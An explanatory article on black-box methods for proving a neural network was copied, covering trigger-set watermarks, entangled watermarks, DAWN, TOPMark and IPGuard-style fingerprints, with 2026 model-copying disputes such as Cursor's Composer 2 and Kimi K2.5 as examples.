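# Black-box ownership verification for neural networks: how a suspect model is queried and how a verdict of piracy is reached

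## What does it mean to show that a model was copied by asking it questions?

Black-box ownership verification refers to methods for deciding whether one neural network was derived from another when the tester can only send inputs to the suspect network and read its outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters, which its developer sets by training. The weights are the most expensive part to produce, and anyone who obtains them can run the network under another name. Researchers first built these tests for image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, and later for large language models, which generate text.

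A dispute from March 2026 was well suited to this kind of test. Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, launched a coding model named Composer 2 that was available only inside its own products. Cursor did not mention in the announcement that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an openly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer who posts as Fynn discovered this within hours by routing the editor's traffic through a proxy and finding "kimi-k2p5-rl" in the model identifier of an outgoing request. Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who examined the model themselves.

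Suppose Cursor had renamed the identifier and kept quiet. An outsider would then have had Composer 2's answers and little else. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company had changed Kimi K2.5 by then. Cursor continued the model's pretraining on a large, mostly code-based dataset, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A Cursor vice-president put Kimi's share of the total computation at about a quarter. The owner in such a case wants to establish where the weights came from, but can only infer this from how the model behaves now.

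Even a correct inference that Cursor's model was derived from Kimi K2.5 would not have shown that it was stolen. Moonshot's public statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". The remaining dispute was about credit. Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K2, which Willison (2026) quoted in July, requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently, and VentureBeat thought Cursor might not have met such a requirement.

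### The parties, and how a model gets away

The *owner* is the party that says someone took its model. The *host* runs the *suspect model* and controls what it returns. A *judge* examines the evidence and gives the verdict. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls the owner the *accuser*, which is the better word when the owner's honesty is in doubt. The owner wants the test to identify a copy however much the host has altered it, and a guilty host wants to alter the copy just enough to avoid detection. An innocent host wants protection from a test that would convict anybody. The judge needs only ordinary query access to the suspect model, so the host need not know about the test.

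*A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) lists ways a model's weights can leak: malicious insiders, attacks on the servers that hold the model, and side-channel attacks, which reconstruct secrets from physical traces of a computation such as its timing or power use.

When a model's weights are public, the violation is breaking the licence. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for language models, describes two ways this happens. Someone may use an open model for a purpose that its licence forbids, or may fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset) and present the result as their own work. The survey's example is a Stanford student group that passed off a model named MiniCPM as its own.

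In *extraction*, an attacker copies a model without access to its weights. According to Boenisch, the attacker gathers unlabelled inputs that resemble the owner's training data, sends them to the owner's service, records the outputs, and trains a new network, the *surrogate*, on the resulting pairs. Boenisch distinguishes fidelity extraction, where the surrogate should reproduce the original closely, including its mistakes, from task accuracy extraction, where it need only solve roughly the same task. The distinction matters for verification because shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, and an attacker who only wants to solve the task has no reason to preserve the mistakes.

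For language models, this kind of copying is usually called distillation, and accusations of it have become a matter of international politics. In September 2026, OpenAI alleged that Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Two months earlier, researchers had responded to a similar American charge against Moonshot's Kimi K3 by pointing to the lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In another dispute that year, Moonshot was the owner of the model allegedly copied.

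A service can also look like it runs a copied model when it has no copy, because it forwards its users' questions to the owner's service and passes back the replies. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) describes a Chinese regulator's reported inquiry into accusations that two companies were routing user prompts to Anthropic's model Claude. If a service did this with every prompt, a test of its outputs would find a nearly perfect match, since the owner's model would be producing them.

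### Four relations between two models

Two models can resemble each other for quite different reasons, and the tests differ in which reasons they count.

In the simplest case, the host runs the *same weights* as the owner. With *modified weights*, the host starts from the owner's weights and changes them, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. The changes may include further training, compression (such as storing each weight at lower precision), and merging, which combines the weights of several models into one.

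A model *trained on the other's outputs* inherits its behaviour but none of its weights, and may have a different internal design. When two models are *trained on the same data*, neither is derived from the other. They resemble each other because they learned from the same examples, much as two pupils using the same textbook might make the same mistake.

A *derived model*, in the broad sense, is any model made from the owner's by copying, modification or training on its outputs. An *independent model* is one whose developer made no use of the owner's model, even if it performs the same task and learned from similar data. Liu and colleagues use this distinction. Shao and colleagues define "derived" more narrowly, requiring the suspect model to inherit a substantial portion of the owner's learned parameters. Read literally, their definition excludes a surrogate trained from scratch on the owner's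 outputs, although they also list model stealing among the threats. Dataset inference, one of the schemes in Liu and colleagues' survey, uses a third criterion. It tests for signs that the suspect model learned from the owner's private training data, so it can implicate a host that never used the owner's model.

| Relation to the owner's model | Liu and colleagues | Shao and colleagues | Dataset inference |
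|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | derived | derived | counts as theft |
| Modified weights | derived | derived | counts as theft |
| Trained on its outputs | derived | outside the literal definition | counts as theft |
| Trained on the same data | independent | independent | counts as theft if the data were private |

OpenAI's complaint against Moonshot belongs in the third row, where the definitions disagree. For language models, the last two rows are also hard to tell apart. Developers train on overlapping collections of public web text, which now contains a lot of chatbot output, so a model can pick up another's habits even if its developer never queried the other model.

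### What the tester can see

A host that offers its model only as a service keeps the weights on its own machines, so the tester cannot compare weights. The interface determines what the tester gets instead.

With *label-only* access, a classifier returns just the name of one class. With *top-k probabilities*, it returns the k most likely classes and the probability it assigns to each. Two models may both label a picture "dog", one with probability 0.97 and the other with 0.58, so probabilities can distinguish models that return the same labels.

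A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Some services disclose some of these *token probabilities*. With *text-only* access, the tester sees only the finished reply, which provides the least information. The reply is also usually partly random, so the same question can produce different text each time. Shao and colleagues point out that the host may also have placed hidden instructions before the user's question, or attached a search system that feeds documents to the model. Either can change the replies without changing the model's weights.

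Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect the result of a test. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) studied resellers who start a conversation with the model a customer pays for and then switch to a cheaper one. A text classifier's detection rate for DeepSeek fell from 0.97 to 0.72 when DeepSeek took over a conversation that Claude Sonnet had begun, and Tian traced the drop to imitation of the earlier style. Tests that used specially chosen questions and were calibrated on fresh conversations wrongly flagged models that had not been swapped, at rates of up to 100% in long conversations. Tian's customers want to know whether a model was replaced, while an owner wants to know whether it was copied, but in both cases a tester who compares replies given in different contexts may be measuring the effect of the context.

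### Choosing questions that tell models apart

Answers to ordinary questions are weak evidence of copying, even when the interface returns a lot of information. Two independent classifiers that each label 95% of pictures correctly will agree on at least 90% of them, because they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Their accuracy alone explains that level of agreement. An owner therefore needs inputs on which its model, and any models derived from it, respond differently from other models. These inputs and their expected outputs form the *trigger set*.

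An owner can get a trigger set from a watermark or a fingerprint. A *watermark* is odd behaviour that the owner trains into a model so as to recognise it later, for example by teaching a classifier to label certain abstract images "cat". A *fingerprint* is distinctive behaviour that the owner finds in a finished model without changing it. Many papers on language models also use "fingerprint" for a planted mark, but Shao and colleagues class those methods as watermarking. An owner can look for a fingerprint at any time, even after releasing copies of the model, when it is too late to plant a watermark in them.

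Many fingerprints for classifiers use *adversarial examples*, which are inputs with a small change, often too small to see, that makes a model give a wrong output. To make one from a picture $x$, as Liu and colleagues write it, one looks for the change $r$ that minimises

$$L(F(x+r),\,y') + \alpha\lVert r\rVert .$$

Here $F$ is the model and $y'$ is a wrong label chosen in advance. The loss $L$ is small when the model's output for the altered picture is close to $y'$. The second term grows with the size of the change, and the constant $\alpha$ sets that term's weight. The result is a picture that still looks like a dog but that this model labels "truck".

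Such examples often fool other models too, a property known as *transferability*. For an ownership test, they must still fool a copy after it has been fine-tuned, or the test will miss it, but they must not fool independent models, or the test will flag those as copies too. There is no obvious reason why transfer should stop exactly at the boundary between derived and independent models, and much of the argument about these tests is over whether it does.

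### The general protocol

Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes for classifiers (11 watermarks and 5 fingerprints) and fitted them all into one two-stage procedure.

In *claim generation*, the owner prepares the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the expected outputs $y_1,\dots,y_n$, any auxiliary data the scheme needs, and a commitment. A *commitment* is a short string that the owner computes from the evidence and publishes. It reveals nothing about the evidence, and the owner cannot later claim that it was computed from different evidence. In this protocol, the commitment covers the owner's identity, its model, the trigger set and the auxiliary data. A *timestamp*, obtained for instance by posting the string on a dated public bulletin board, proves that the evidence existed by a certain day. Most published schemes do not mention timestamps, and some do not mention commitments. Liu and colleagues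 added both because an accuser who can choose the questions after seeing the suspect model can make a case much more easily.

*Claim verification* begins when the owner accuses a host. The judge runs the trigger set through both models and scores each output with a verification function $v$, which equals 1 if the output counts as a match and 0 if it does not. For a typical watermark, a match means that the model returned the expected label and that this label is wrong for the picture. The *match rate* of a model $F$ is the share of matches:

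$$\text{match rate}(F)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v\big(F(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The judge accepts the claim only if four checks succeed:

1. The owner's model has a match rate above the *threshold* $T$.
2. The suspect model has a match rate above $T$.
3. The commitment opens correctly to the owner's identity, model and trigger set.
4. The owner's timestamp is earlier than the host's, if the host has one.

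Suppose the trigger set has 100 inputs and $T$ is 0.60. The owner's model returns 98 of the expected outputs and the suspect model returns 71, so the judge declares the suspect model derived from the owner's, provided the seals are valid. A score of 71 is strong evidence of copying if independent models typically score 5 on the same inputs, but almost no evidence if they typically score 65. The judge therefore has to set $T$ before any claim arrives, using models whose origin is known.

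The fourth check protects only a host that made an early commitment to its own model, because a host without one has no date to compare with the owner's. The first check requires the owner to let the judge run the owner's model, which a company guarding a trade secret may not like.

Liu and colleagues' definition requires that every model other than the owner's fail to match on the trigger set. A match shows that a suspect model was derived from the owner's only if this condition holds. Nobody can test every independent model, including those that do not exist yet, so in practice the owner or judge tests a handful and hopes that they are typical.

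Shao and colleagues' survey gives a simpler version for language models. One function extracts a fingerprint from the owner's model, and another uses that fingerprint to test the suspect model, returning 1 or 0. Some methods use specific questions with expected replies, so the match rate applies directly. In others, the tester compares the general character of the two models' output and applies a threshold to the similarity score in the same way. The framework sets an owner or auditor against an adversary but includes no judge and no commitment, so it doesn't establish when the owner chose its questions.

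### Two ways to be wrong

A *false positive* is an independent model that the judge declares derived. A *false negative* is a derived model that the judge declares independent. In the watermarking literature, Boenisch calls a low false negative rate *reliability* and a low false positive rate *integrity*. She also notes that a test that indicated ownership of every model would detect every copy but be useless. A detection rate is therefore meaningless without the false positive rate of the same test at the same threshold.

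Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. A host that knows roughly where the threshold lies can cause a false negative by modifying its copy until the match rate drops below it. A *false claim* is a false positive that a dishonest accuser causes deliberately, by choosing a trigger set that independent models will match too.

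## How is a secret mark trained into a classifier, and how is it read back?

An owner can mark a classifier by training it to give wrong answers to a short list of secret inputs. Most later schemes build on the version that Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) developed in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*. Large networks have many more weights than their task requires, so they can memorise arbitrary answers to a few inputs without getting noticeably worse at anything else. Security researchers already considered this a danger, because someone who controls the training can plant a *backdoor* that makes the network misbehave on inputs only they know. Adi and colleagues used a backdoor as the owner's signature.

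### Training on wrong answers

The owner first collects pictures unrelated to the classifier's task. Adi and colleagues used 100 abstract images to mark networks that classify CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dog, ship and automobile. For each abstract image, they chose one of the ten classes at random as the expected answer, which for one image was "automobile".

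Because the labels are random, a few leaked pairs give no information about the others. Random labels also make the chance of an accidental match easy to calculate. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), who reused the scheme with 50 triggers in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, explain that the owner draws each label uniformly from $C$ classes without looking at the suspect model. An independent model therefore matches each label with probability $1/C$, even if it classifies every abstract image as a ship. They ran 36,000 trials per dataset on models with no mark or with another owner's mark, and false positives occurred about as often as the calculation predicts.

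The owner then trains on the ordinary data and the trigger set together. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, write the joint objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\big[L(F_\theta(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_W}\big[L(F_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D$ for the ordinary data, $D_W$ for the trigger set and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average. The loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the expected label. If the network gives "automobile" a probability of 0.1 for the abstract image, the loss is 2.3, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. Training reduces this loss, so it moves the network towards the planted answer just as it does towards correct ones.

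The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the mark. Adi and colleagues did not use an explicit $\lambda$, but they added two trigger images to every batch of 100 ordinary ones, which amounts to $\lambda=0.02$. Despite this small weight, the network saw each trigger about ten times as often as any ordinary image, because there were only 100 triggers.

Memorising the triggers seems to require training that corrects errors. Poursiami and colleagues worked mainly with hyperdimensional classifiers, which represent each class by one very long vector. Two versions that adjust the vectors after every error learned nearly all 50 triggers when these made up 1% of the training examples. A simpler version that adds up the examples in a single pass matched between 3.0 and 7.7 of the 50 on average, roughly what chance would give.

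### Reading the mark back

In Adi and colleagues' procedure, the judge first confirms that the expected labels are wrong for their pictures. Otherwise an accuser could submit ordinary photographs with correct labels, and any competent classifier would match them. The judge then checks the owner's commitments and counts the matches, as in the general protocol. In the formal version, the judge accepts the claim if the share of triggers the suspect model misses is no higher than the error rate allowed for the task itself.

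An unmarked CIFAR-10 network matched 7% of the triggers, while a marked one matched all of them. The mark did no visible harm to accuracy, as the marked network classified 93.81% of ordinary test pictures correctly, against 93.42% for the unmarked one. On ImageNet, which has about 1,000 classes, the match rates were 0% for the unmarked network and 100% for the marked one, and their accuracy differed by 0.13 percentage points.

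The judge has to keep the trigger set secret, because a host that learns the pairs can retrain its model to give different answers to those inputs. A thief who doesn't know them can still fine-tune the model and hope the mark fades. Adi and colleagues allowed this attacker as many training examples and passes through the data as the original training used. A mark present from the start of training survived all four kinds of fine-tuning they tried. A mark added to a finished network was weaker, especially when they reset the output layer and retrained the whole network.

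A thief's own mark has the same weakness. When a second set of 100 triggers was planted in a marked network, later fine-tuning damaged the second mark and left the first intact.

A CIFAR-10 network still matched 72% of the triggers after they retrained it on a different image dataset. This result is less useful to an outside tester than it looks, because they measured it after restoring the network's original output layer, which nobody can do to a model they can only query.

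### Why copying the answers erases the mark

Fine-tuning starts from the marked weights. Extraction starts from a fresh network, and an ordinary mark rarely survives it. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show why with a network small enough to work through by hand. Its task is to output 1 if two numbers between 0 and 1 add up to more than 1. Its mark is to output 1 whenever the second number is −1, a value that never occurs in ordinary use. The network outputs 1 when this score is positive:

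$$R(x_1)+2R(x_2)-R(x_2+2)+1,\qquad R(z)=\max(0,z).$$

For ordinary inputs the score simplifies to $x_1+x_2-1$, which is what the task requires. If $x_2=-1$, the score is $x_1$, which is positive, so the mark works. A thief who sends only ordinary inputs and trains on the replies gets a surrogate with the score $0.96R(x_1)+1.08R(x_2)-1$. The surrogate is almost as good at the task, but at $x_2=-1$ its score is at most −0.04, so it outputs 0. The thief has removed the mark without knowing what it was, because none of the queries had $x_2=-1$.

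Jia and colleagues saw the same separation inside a small network for handwritten digits. They marked it using digits with a white square in one corner, which activated fewer neurons than ordinary digits did, and different ones. Their remedy, *entangled watermark embedding* (EWE), makes the network recognise both kinds of input by the same internal features.

The owner picks a source class and a target class, say 1 and 9. The triggers are pictures of a 1 with a small square stamped on them, and all of them have the expected label "9". During training, the owner alternates several ordinary batches with one batch that mixes stamped 1s and genuine 9s. The loss for the mixed batch is

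$$L_{\text{total}}=L-\kappa\sum_{l}\mathrm{SNNL}_l,$$

where the sum runs over the network's layers and SNNL is the *soft nearest neighbour loss*. For the activations $z_1,\dots,z_N$ that the pictures in the batch produce in one layer, it is

$$\mathrm{SNNL}=-\frac1N\sum_{i}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;g_j=g_i}e^{-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\lVert z_i-z_k\rVert^2/\tau}}.$$

The group $g_i$ records whether picture $i$ is a stamped 1 or a genuine 9, and $\tau$ controls how much distant neighbours count. If each picture's near neighbours all belong to its own group, the fraction is close to 1 and the SNNL is close to zero. The SNNL grows as the groups mix. The total loss subtracts the SNNL, so training rewards mixing, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly. A thief who copies the way the network recognises 9s should then also copy some of the mark.

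To test this, Jia and colleagues had each marked network label its own training data, then trained a surrogate on the newly labeled data. The table shows the match rate minus that of an unmarked model, before and after extraction, for EWE and an ordinary mark.

| Data | Ordinary mark | EWE | Accuracy lost to EWE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.98% → 0.31% | 99.90% → 65.68% | 0.12 |
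| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 98.76% → 8.96% | 87.83% → 58.10% | 0.17 |
| Clothing, deeper network | 75.60% → 5.68% | 94.24% → 24.63% | 3.31 |
| Spoken words | 98.67% → 3.55% | 96.49% → 41.65% | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.90% → 7.83% | 25.74% → 18.74% | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.37% → 8.31% | 67.87% → 21.55% | 0.26 |

EWE clearly helps, but much less on the harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, even the original model did not learn either mark well, and the 18.74% has a standard deviation of 12.3 points, so some surrogates must have carried very little of the mark. Jia and colleagues calculate that even this rate lets an owner claim the model with 95% confidence after just under 100 queries. That is a low standard for an accusation of theft, since it accepts one false alarm in twenty.

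EWE also depends on keeping the pair of classes secret. With ten classes there are 90 possible pairs, and a thief who guesses the right one can train the surrogate to separate the two groups again. On Fashion-MNIST, a correct guess reduced the mark's success rate from 48.81% to 6.34%, and a wrong guess reduced it to 22.82%.

*On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) ties the mark to the classifier's task by fusing two training pictures from different classes into each trigger and labelling it as a third class. The method also switches off random weights during training, so that the mark spreads through the whole network. The mark survived fine-tuning and pruning, which deletes weights that seem to matter little. For marks that use abstract or synthetic triggers, Poursiami and colleagues found in 2026 that extraction still removed the mark from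 every type of classifier they tested, including ordinary neural networks.

### Marking the answers instead of the model

*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) puts the mark in the service's answers, in case a thief uses them to train a surrogate model. The owner leaves the original model unchanged and adds a component to the service that deliberately gives wrong answers to a tiny share of queries. A thief who trains on the service's answers also trains on the wrong ones, and the surrogate then carries the mark.

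The component has to choose those queries in a way that nobody else can predict. It combines each input with a secret key in a cryptographic hash function, which returns 256 bits that look random to anyone without the key. It reads the first 128 bits as a number and alters the answer if

$$\text{number}<r\times2^{128},$$

where $r$ is the share of answers to alter. The other 128 bits determine how it shuffles the highest class probabilities, so the reply looks normal but names the wrong class.

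The same input always gets the same reply, whichever account sends it, so a thief learns nothing by repeating a query or comparing replies across accounts. But changing one pixel would normally change the hash, so the thief could send near-identical copies of a picture and discard any whose answers disagree. To prevent this, Szyller and colleagues propose hashing a coarse summary of the picture, taken from a middle layer of the model. In a test on handwritten digits, small changes left the summary the same for at least 85% of the altered queries.

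The service records which altered answers it gave each customer and uses each customer's list as a separate trigger set. A match therefore also identifies the account from which the thief got the answers.

A mark requires very few wrong answers. Szyller and colleagues protected six models by altering between 0.027% and 0.426% of their answers, a share they derived from a strict limit on accidental matches. One CIFAR-10 model needed 109 altered answers in 100,000. The surrogates they then extracted from the six models reproduced between 71% and 100% of the altered answers.

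This protection also gives honest customers wrong answers, because the service cannot distinguish them from thieves and gives everyone the same share of errors. An error rate of one in a thousand is negligible for a photo album but would be hard to defend in medical diagnosis. DAWN does not protect against someone who steals the weights, since the model itself carries no mark. It also assumes that the thief accepts the service's answers as true. A thief with plenty of data can remove the mark by fine-tuning the surrogate or by extracting a second surrogate from the first.

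### How much can one label carry?

Abstract triggers cost no accuracy but don't survive extraction, while EWE survives better and costs some accuracy. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Hu and colleagues argue that any scheme that reads only labels faces this choice. Their argument uses *mutual information*, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces one's uncertainty about $B$. Let $\hat Y$ be the label that the model returns, $Y_{\text{task}}$ the correct class, and $Y_w$ the label that the mark calls for, chosen independently of the correct class. Then

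$$I(\hat Y;Y_w\mid Y_{\text{task}})\;\le\;\log C-I(\hat Y;Y_{\text{task}}).$$

A label chosen from $C$ classes can carry at most $\log C$ of information, and the part that identifies the correct class cannot also carry the mark.

With ten classes, a label can carry $\log_2 10=3.32$ bits. If the classes are equally common and the model is always right, all 3.32 bits identify the correct class and none are left for a mark. If the model is instead right 94.6% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, the label gives 2.85 bits about the correct class, which leaves 0.47 bits. But a mark that assigns each trigger one of the ten labels at random needs 3.32 bits per trigger.

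The inequality is sound, but it applies only to inputs whose label must both give the correct class and carry the mark. A hundred secret pictures need not lower accuracy on all the others, because a network that can recognise the secret pictures can ignore their correct class and use the whole label for the mark. DAWN's surrogates did something close to this. One CIFAR-10 surrogate reproduced all of its altered answers and still scored 88.41% on the task, compared with 88.27% for a surrogate trained on unaltered ones. The conflict appears when the owner wants the network to treat triggers and ordinary inputs alike, so that a thief can't remove the mark separately. How much this lowers accuracy has to be measured by experiment.

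Hu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, using 250 rotated training pictures from a single class as triggers. They gave every trigger the same wrong label in one version and its own random label in the other. An unmarked model scored 93.83% on the task and matched the labels of 9.20% of the triggers.

| Expected labels | Task accuracy | Match rate | After fine-tuning | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
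| One fixed wrong label | 82.52% | 95.47% | 10.13% | 46.53% |
| Random labels | 91.55% | 92.27% | 16.13% | 13.07% |

The fixed label lowered accuracy by 11.31 points. That is close to the tenth of the test pictures that belong to any one class, so the network had probably learned to mislabel most of one class, rotated or not. Random labels lowered accuracy by 2.28 points, presumably because the network had to memorise the pictures individually. Fine-tuning removed both marks almost completely. The fixed label survived better than random labels only when the model was extracted by distillation.

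Hu and colleagues also compared published schemes on CIFAR-10, using 20 marked and 20 unmarked models for each. The attacker had a fifth of the original training data. The next table gives the share of marked models that the test still identified after each attack, with the threshold set so that it wrongly identified at most 5% of unmarked models as marked. Besides the schemes described above, the table includes a scheme that stamps logos on ordinary pictures; MEA-Defender (2024), which builds composite triggers; and the class-feature watermark (2026). The last row is Hu and colleagues' own scheme.

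| Scheme | Accuracy lost (points) | Detected after fine-tuning | Detected after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| Logos | 0.4 | 5% | 10% |
| EWE | 3.1 | 60% | 80% |
| MEA-Defender | 17.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Class-feature watermark | 0.9 | 100% | 100% |
| TOPMark | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |

The first four rows fit the argument well. The class-feature watermark does not, because it also relies on labels yet resisted both attacks while lowering accuracy by less than a point. But detection fell to 55% when the attacker combined pruning with fine-tuning, and the mark lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on a third image dataset. Even so, labels seem to leave more room for a watermark than the idea of a deadlock suggests.

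Some of these figures differ considerably from those the schemes' designers reported. Adi and colleagues' mark survived in their own fine-tuning tests, but the test here detected it in only a fifth of the models. This is probably because Adi and colleagues fine-tuned at the low learning rate used at the end of training, whereas Hu and colleagues used a method that other researchers had designed to remove watermarks. EWE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points here and by 0.41 points in Jia and colleagues' experiment, which used the same pictures but a less accurate network.

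### Reading the runner-up probabilities

TOPMark avoids the competition for the label by placing the mark in the probabilities of the classes that did not win. The owner takes ordinary training inputs, changes them slightly, for instance by rotating a picture or replacing words with synonyms, and assigns each one a secret bit, 0 or 1. The judge reads the bit back from the service's list of the $k$ most likely classes:

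1. Set aside the class that the model predicts.
2. Divide the remaining classes into two groups, using a hash of the owner's identity, the model's identity and a secret key.
3. Average the probabilities in each group. The group with the higher average gives the bit.

Suppose the service returns dog 0.90, cat 0.05, horse 0.03, deer 0.01 and truck 0.01, and the key puts cat and truck in group 0 and horse and deer in group 1. Group 0 has the higher average, 0.03 against 0.02, so the bit is 0. The predicted class is still "dog". During training, the owner adds a loss term that rewards the correct bit for each trigger. Unmarked models get about half the bits right by chance.

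Because the rule works with averages, it applies to lists of any length, and small random errors in the probabilities tend to cancel out. The hash rule also has no adjustable parameters, so a dishonest accuser can't tune it to find a "mark" in somebody else's model, as they could if the judge read the mark with a trained network. The owner still needs a dated commitment to the triggers, bits and key.

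On six datasets of images, text and shopping records, TOPMark changed task accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Across the three image datasets and four kinds of attack, the test detected an average of 99.5% of the marked models, compared with 88.6% for the best competing method, which needs access to the weights. Detection was lowest, at 55%, when an attacker copied a CIFAR-100 model using only its output labels, although the copy's accuracy had also dropped, from 75.6% to 52.5%.

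TOPMark needs a service that returns probabilities. The main experiments used the probabilities of all classes, but in a separate test on two datasets, the top three worked nearly as well. Hu and colleagues point out that commercial services from Google and Amazon already return ranked lists of this kind. However, a suspected host can change its interface to return only the top label, leaving no lower-ranked classes from which to read the mark.

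All the figures for TOPMark come from its designers, who also ran the rival schemes. They repeated every setting 20 times and left out no runs, which is better practice than usual. But designers' own tests have been a poor guide to how well a mark survives. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, ran six existing attacks against 11 schemes, including abstract images and EWE. Every scheme failed against at least two of the attacks, and ten of the 11 original papers had considered at most three of the six.

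## How can a classifier that carries no planted mark be recognised?

An owner who released a classifier without a watermark can still look for a fingerprint. Training determines many details of a classifier that the task does not specify, and a copy may retain them. Most of these details concern the *decision boundary*, the border between inputs that get one label and inputs that get another.

The boundary is easiest to picture for a classifier with only two inputs, such as one that sorts apples from pears by two measurements. Each fruit is then a point on a flat map, and the classifier labels everything left of a winding line "apple" and everything right of it "pear". Where the training data include plenty of fruit on both sides, any accurate classifier must put the line in roughly the same place. In the emptier parts of the map, the line's position depends on accidents such as the random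 weights at the start of training. Two classifiers can therefore agree on nearly every real fruit and still have quite different lines. A CIFAR-10 picture is also a point, but with 3,072 coordinates instead of two.

### Points just past the boundary

*IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) builds a fingerprint from inputs close to this line. Suppose that at one height on the map the owner's line crosses at 5.0, a fine-tuned copy's at 5.1, and the lines of two independent classifiers at 4.6 and 5.8. The owner's model and the copy both label a test point at 5.3 a pear, while the classifier whose line is at 5.8 labels it an apple. The classifier whose line is at 4.6 also labels it a pear, by chance, so the owner needs many such points. A point at 5.05 would be too close to the owner's line, because the copy would label it an apple, and a point at 8 would be too far away, because every classifier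 would label it a pear.

To find such points in a real network, IPGuard picks two classes $i$ and $j$, starts from an input that the network labels $i$, and adjusts it step by step to minimise

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(Z_i(x)-Z_j(x)+k\big)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\max_{t\neq i,j}Z_t(x)-Z_i(x)\big).$$

Here $Z_i(x)$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term is zero once class $j$ leads class $i$ by at least $k$, and the second is zero once no class other than $j$ scores above $i$. The search stops when both are zero, which leaves $x$ slightly inside class $j$, with $i$ as the runner-up. A larger $k$ puts the point farther from the boundary, so more altered copies of the network will give it the same label, but so will more independent models.

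Cao and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 100 such points. They made 15 altered copies of the owner's model by fine-tuning, partial retraining and pruning. Most copies matched on every point, and the lowest match rate was 71%, for a copy that had lost seven sixteenths of the filters in most of its layers. They also trained 50 networks with the owner's architecture and training pictures but different random starting weights. These matched on 0% to 9% of the points, and 30 classifiers of other types scored lower. Any threshold between 10% and 71% would have sorted all 95 models correctly. The choice of $j$ probably helped keep the independent models' scores low. The method worked best when $j$ was the class to which the owner's model gave the lowest probability for the starting picture, because another model would rarely predict that class by chance.

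The verdict depends on the assumption, stated by Cao and colleagues, that a copy's decision boundary stays closer to the owner's than any independent model's does. They did not test extraction, where this assumption fails. A surrogate starts from fresh weights, so its boundary can end up elsewhere in regions without data. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) tested IPGuard on such surrogates in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*. The surrogates matched the owner's model on 17.6% of the points on average, compared with 16.3% for independent models.

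An innocent model could also break the assumption if its boundary resembled the owner's for some reason other than copying. Suppose two companies separately fine-tune the same public network for the same task. Fine-tuning barely moved the boundary in these experiments, so both products might keep much of the public network's boundary and match each other's fingerprints. The experiments did not test this case, because the independent CIFAR networks all had their own random starting weights. Researchers are also still studying the right distance from the boundary, which *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) calls a fundamental challenge for this family of methods.

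### Mistakes that copies inherit

Lukas and colleagues wanted a fingerprint that would survive extraction. They looked for *conferrable* adversarial examples, which make the owner's model and its copies, but not independent models, give the same wrong answer. On the fruit map, the owner would draw the lines of several surrogates and several independent classifiers, then keep only the points that every surrogate labels as pears and every independent classifier labels as apples.

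The owner therefore needs two groups of comparison models. Lukas and colleagues trained 18 surrogates $\mathcal S$ on labels from the owner's model and 18 independent models $\mathcal R$ on the true labels. For a picture $x$ and a wrong label $t$, the conferrability score is

$$\mathrm{Confer}(x,t)=\Pr_{M\in\mathcal S}[M(x)=t]\,\Big(1-\Pr_{M\in\mathcal R}[M(x)=t]\Big).$$

A picture's score is the share of surrogates that give it the wrong label multiplied by the share of independent models that do not. Only pictures that scored at least 0.95 were kept. With 18 models in each group, one exception reduces the score to 17/18, or 0.944, so a picture was kept only if all the surrogates gave it the wrong label and none of the independent models did.

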